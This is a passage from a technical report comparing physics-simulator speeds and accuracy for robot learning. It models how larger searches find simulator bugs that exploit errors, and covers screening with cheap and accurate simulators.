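Published speeds are hard to compare. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* argues that a speed figure means little without the number of copies, the graphics card, the time steps, the solver iterations, and whether it includes rendering and learning. Isaac Lab's figure of over 900,000 frames per second comes from eight cards and includes learning, while the 150,000 steps per second reported for a robot hand in its predecessor, Isaac Gym, comes from one card and excludes learning. An engine's name may not identify its physics either, because Newton lets users choose among several solvers,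 including MuJoCo Warp, and Isaac Lab can now run on Newton instead of PhysX.

### What sets the cost

For a rigid-body engine, the work needed to simulate one second of motion is roughly

(1/h) × (a + bp + ckn).

Here h is the time step, p is the number of pairs of shapes the engine checks for contact, k is the number of solver iterations and n is the number of contacts. The constants a, b and c depend on the robot and the hardware. Halving the time step doubles the whole cost. Doubling the iterations doubles only the last term, which is tiny for an arm moving through empty air and large for a hand full of objects. (With some solvers, the cost grows faster than the number of contacts.)

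Checking fewer pairs of shapes for contact can make a simulator much faster. MJX, an older version of MuJoCo for graphics cards, checks all 502 pairs on the G1 robot at every step. When Al-Hafez and colleagues kept only the 14 pairs between the feet and the floor, MJX ran up to 9.4 times as fast. MuJoCo Warp sped up by less than 5 percent, because it already discards pairs that are far apart. Removing the other pairs also lets the robot swing an arm through its own body, which a search could exploit.

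This may explain some conflicting advice. *Combining GPU and CPU for accelerating evolutionary computing workloads* (2025) found MuJoCo hard to speed up with graphics cards and recommended clusters of ordinary processors. With all 502 pairs, MJX simulating 8,192 humanoids on a powerful graphics card was indeed slower than MuJoCo simulating eight on a processor. But for a simulated fruit fly, *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) reports up to 40 times the speed of an earlier processor-based system.

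Longer time steps also save computing, but steps that are too long make a simulation unstable. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites an early comparison in which engines run past that limit in effect simulated different physics, and a simulated hand could no longer hold its object.

The computation needed for accuracy rises faster in a fluid simulator. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid produces eight times as many cells, and the time step usually has to be at least halved too, so the computation rises at least 16-fold.

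Simulators can sometimes run faster without losing accuracy. Habitat and iGibson both use the Bullet engine, but Habitat runs about 1,200 percent faster, and Truong and colleagues note that it connects to Bullet through faster low-level code. *MuJoCoUni* (Jia and Wu, 2026) keeps MuJoCo's physics unchanged and improves how a program manages many copies of a scene. With 16 threads on one processor, it reached about 1.2 million physics steps per second for a four-legged robot and 290,000 for a detailed humanoid. Resetting 4,096 copies took 3.5 milliseconds instead of 53.

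### The Genesis speed claims

The Genesis team released its engine in December 2024 and advertised 43 million steps per second for a Franka arm on one graphics card. A blog post then argued that the engine was 150 times slower than claimed. The team replied that it had measured the release figure in a static setting, and it added tests in which the arm moves at random, grasps objects, or has to avoid passing through itself.

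An arm at rest takes among the least computation of anything an engine can simulate, because it has few or no contacts and the solver has almost nothing to correct between steps. A search that trains an arm to grasp needs the steps that take more computation.

The tests by Zhang and colleagues show how much the scene matters. In one, a Franka arm moved at random, with self-collision switched on where the simulator supported it. In another, a stack of 27 cubes fell to the ground. The group also built a real ramp, rolled a steel ball down it into 27 wooden cubes in 16 trials, and compared the positions of the real and simulated cubes after five seconds. The last column gives the average distance between real and simulated cubes, paired to make that average as small as possible.

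| Simulator | Arm, steps per second | Falling cubes, steps per second | Error against real cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrona | Not supported | 481,000 | 211.6 cm |
| Isaac Lab | 1,851,000 | 472,000 | 5.4 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 3,541,000 | 166,000 | 4.2 cm |
| ManiSkill | 149,000 | 74,000 | 2.5 cm |
| Genesis | 11,124,000 | 22,000 | 4.8 cm |
| MJX | 1,905,000 | 5,300 | 4.0 cm |
| MuJoCo Playground | 135,000 | 30 | 3.4 cm |

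Genesis was the fastest with a lone arm, even when the arm moved. With the cubes, it ran about 500 times slower and fell behind four other simulators. The advertised speed was real, but it is a poor guide to speed on tasks with many contacts.

The two fastest simulators with cubes were also the two least accurate. Madrona's cubes slid too far because its solver, as the group had set it up, produced too little friction. A search for ways to throw cubes a long distance would do very well in Madrona because of this error. Among the other simulators, though, the faster ones weren't always less accurate. ManiSkill was the most accurate and still ran faster than three others. It had less than half the error of Isaac Lab, which uses the same PhysX engine. These results come from a single ramp, so they don't establish which simulator is best.

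By 2026 Genesis AI was promoting its Genesis simulator mainly for a different purpose, testing policies before they run on robots. The company's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* says matching a real robot's performance requires tuning every layer, from motors and control to physics and rendering.

### One budget, two simulators

The selection formula from the start of the report shows what a team gets for its computing time. Suppose again that real scores have a standard deviation of 1. A fast simulator, whose errors also have a standard deviation of 1, can score a million candidates in the available computing time. An accurate simulator, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, takes 1,000 times as long per candidate, so it can score 1,000. Suppose also that both simulators contain the same bug, which adds 10 points to one candidate in 10,000.

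| | Cheap, 1,000,000 candidates | Accurate, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's real score, no bug | 3.44 | 3.18 |
| Overestimate, no bug | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| Chance that an exploit wins, with the bug | Nearly 100% | 10% |
| Winner's average real score, with the bug | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Without the bug, the low-compute simulator finds the better candidate, although half of the score it reports is error. A team that can test its winner on a real robot might well prefer this simulator, but one that needs a trustworthy forecast would not.

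When both simulators have the bug, the accurate one looks far safer only because its search usually tries too few candidates to include one that triggers the bug. The less accurate simulator's search includes about 100 such candidates, and one of them wins.

Running the less accurate simulator on only 1,000 candidates would separate the effect of narrower search from that of greater accuracy. An exploit would win 10 percent of the time, the same as with the more accurate simulator, and the winner's real score would average 2.1. So the narrower search accounts for the whole fall in exploits and for the rise in average real score from 1.8 to 2.1, and greater accuracy accounts for the further rise to 2.9.

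The protection disappears when computers get faster. The next table keeps the accurate simulator and increases only the computing power.

| Computing power | Candidates | Chance that an exploit wins | Average real score, bug left in | Average real score, bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 63% | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 100 times | 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
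| 1,000 times | 1,000,000 | 100% | 2.5 | 4.8 |

With the bug left in, ten times the computing power makes the result much worse, because the search often finds one or two candidates that trigger the bug and selects them however bad they are. Only a very large search finds enough of these candidates to select a fairly good one. Fixing the bug becomes more valuable as the search grows.

Increases of this size do happen. OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a cube using 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics cards for 30 hours. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Isaac Gym's developers later reproduced the training in under an hour on a single card.

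The same caution applies to the robotic fish. Lin's policy trained for a million steps in its fluid simulator, which took 11 hours. Al-Hafez and colleagues trained humanoid policies for 153 million steps in about 50 minutes. That many steps would take about 70 days in the fluid simulator. The fish may have learned to swim properly because the simulated water was accurate, but a training run 100 times longer would be a harder test. The formula can't predict the outcome of that test, because reinforcement learning improves one policy gradually instead of drawing candidates at random.

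### Screening cheaply, then rescoring

A team can use both simulators, scoring many candidates with the faster one and then rescoring only the best with the more accurate one. With the same budget as before, it could use half for 500,000 fast scores and half for accurate scores of the top 500.

If there is no bug, the winner has a real score of about 4.6, compared with 3.44 when the less accurate simulator is used alone and 3.18 when the accurate one is used alone. The 500 candidates on the shortlist have an average real score of about 2.4, and the accurate simulator then picks the best of them. It overestimates the winner's score by only about 0.16.

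Bugs change this result in different ways, depending on how common they are and which simulator has them.

| Bug that adds 10 points | Winner's real score |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 |
| In the cheap simulator only, 1 candidate in 10,000 | 4.6 |
| In the cheap simulator only, 1 candidate in 500 | 3.2 |
| In both simulators, 1 candidate in 10,000 | 2.2 |

A rare bug in the less accurate simulator does almost no harm. About 50 exploits reach the 500-place shortlist, the accurate simulator gives them low scores, and 450 good candidates remain. But if 1 candidate in 500 triggers the bug, there are about 1,000 exploits, enough to fill the whole shortlist. The accurate simulator can then only select the best of the exploits, and the team would have done as well without the screening.

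A bug in both simulators is worse, because the search with the faster simulator finds every candidate that triggers it and sends them all to the accurate one for rescoring. A search using only the accurate simulator would have found the bug in just one run out of ten. Screening, like cross-checking, is therefore suited to simulators that fail in different places.

Teams can reserve places on the shortlist for different kinds of behavior, so that one trick can't fill it. They can also rescore a few candidates early, fix any bugs they find, and restart the low-compute search before using the rest of the budget.

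The matrix multiplication search, Apptronik's two-simulator training and Cully's work on a six-legged robot all used some version of this method, though Cully's used the real world in place of an accurate simulator. None of them compared different ways of dividing a fixed budget.

### What larger searches have found

Quality-diversity algorithms, such as the one that filled Cully's table of gaits, are a natural test of wider search. In *Accelerated Quality-Diversity for Robotics Through Massive Parallelism*, Lim, Allard and colleagues (2022) ran such algorithms on parallel hardware and cut run times about a hundredfold, from days to minutes. A speedup of that size would shorten Cully's two-week search to less than four hours.

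Parallel hardware scores candidates in large batches, so the search has fewer rounds in which to build on earlier discoveries. Even so, *Accelerated Quality-Diversity through Massive Parallelism* (2022) reports similar results with large batches and far fewer rounds. *The Quality-Diversity Transformer* (2023) describes runs that simulate hundreds of millions of interactions within a few hours.

These results show that the same search can finish sooner, but not that a larger search finds anything new. *Scaling Policy Gradient Quality-Diversity with Massive Parallelization via Behavioral Variations* (2025) notes that the hardware allows 10 to 100 times as many evaluations per round in the same time. *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023) used some of that capacity to go from 32 to 128 parallel searches, or 65,536 evaluations per round. This improved results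 on three tasks, with a simulated arm, a six-legged robot and a four-legged one, but took much longer to run.

Extra evaluations don't help every algorithm. In *Beyond Speedups*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 evolutionary algorithms on CPUs and graphics cards. On one mathematical test function with 200 variables, two algorithms made much of their progress after the first million evaluations, the point where researchers often stop. On another function, one of those two soon got stuck and hardly improved however long it ran. In 30 seconds each, all 16 tried far more candidates on a graphics card than on a CPU, but only some found better solutions. A search stuck in one region won't find good behaviors or exploits elsewhere. A real search may therefore need many more than a million evaluations to match the formula's million independent candidates.

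These projects score their robot tasks only in simulation, so a higher score could come from a better gait or a better exploit. Several of the projects used Brax, the engine with the highest error rate in tests by Xiao's group. The clearest evidence that longer searches uncover exploits is still the hide-and-seek experiment, where box surfing appeared only after about 380 million games.

How a team uses extra speed could also matter. Cully's search made 40 million attempts to fill about 13,000 cells, or about 3,000 per cell. Suppose 1 attempt in 10,000 triggers a bug large enough to win its cell, and these attempts are spread evenly. About a quarter of the cells would then contain an exploit. If the team made 100 times as many attempts with the same table, nearly every cell would contain one. If it also divided the table into 100 times as many cells, each would still get about 3,000 attempts,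 and about three-quarters would still hold an ordinary gait. Memory would then be the limit, and *Accelerated Quality-Diversity through Massive Parallelism* names it as the main obstacle to larger tables.
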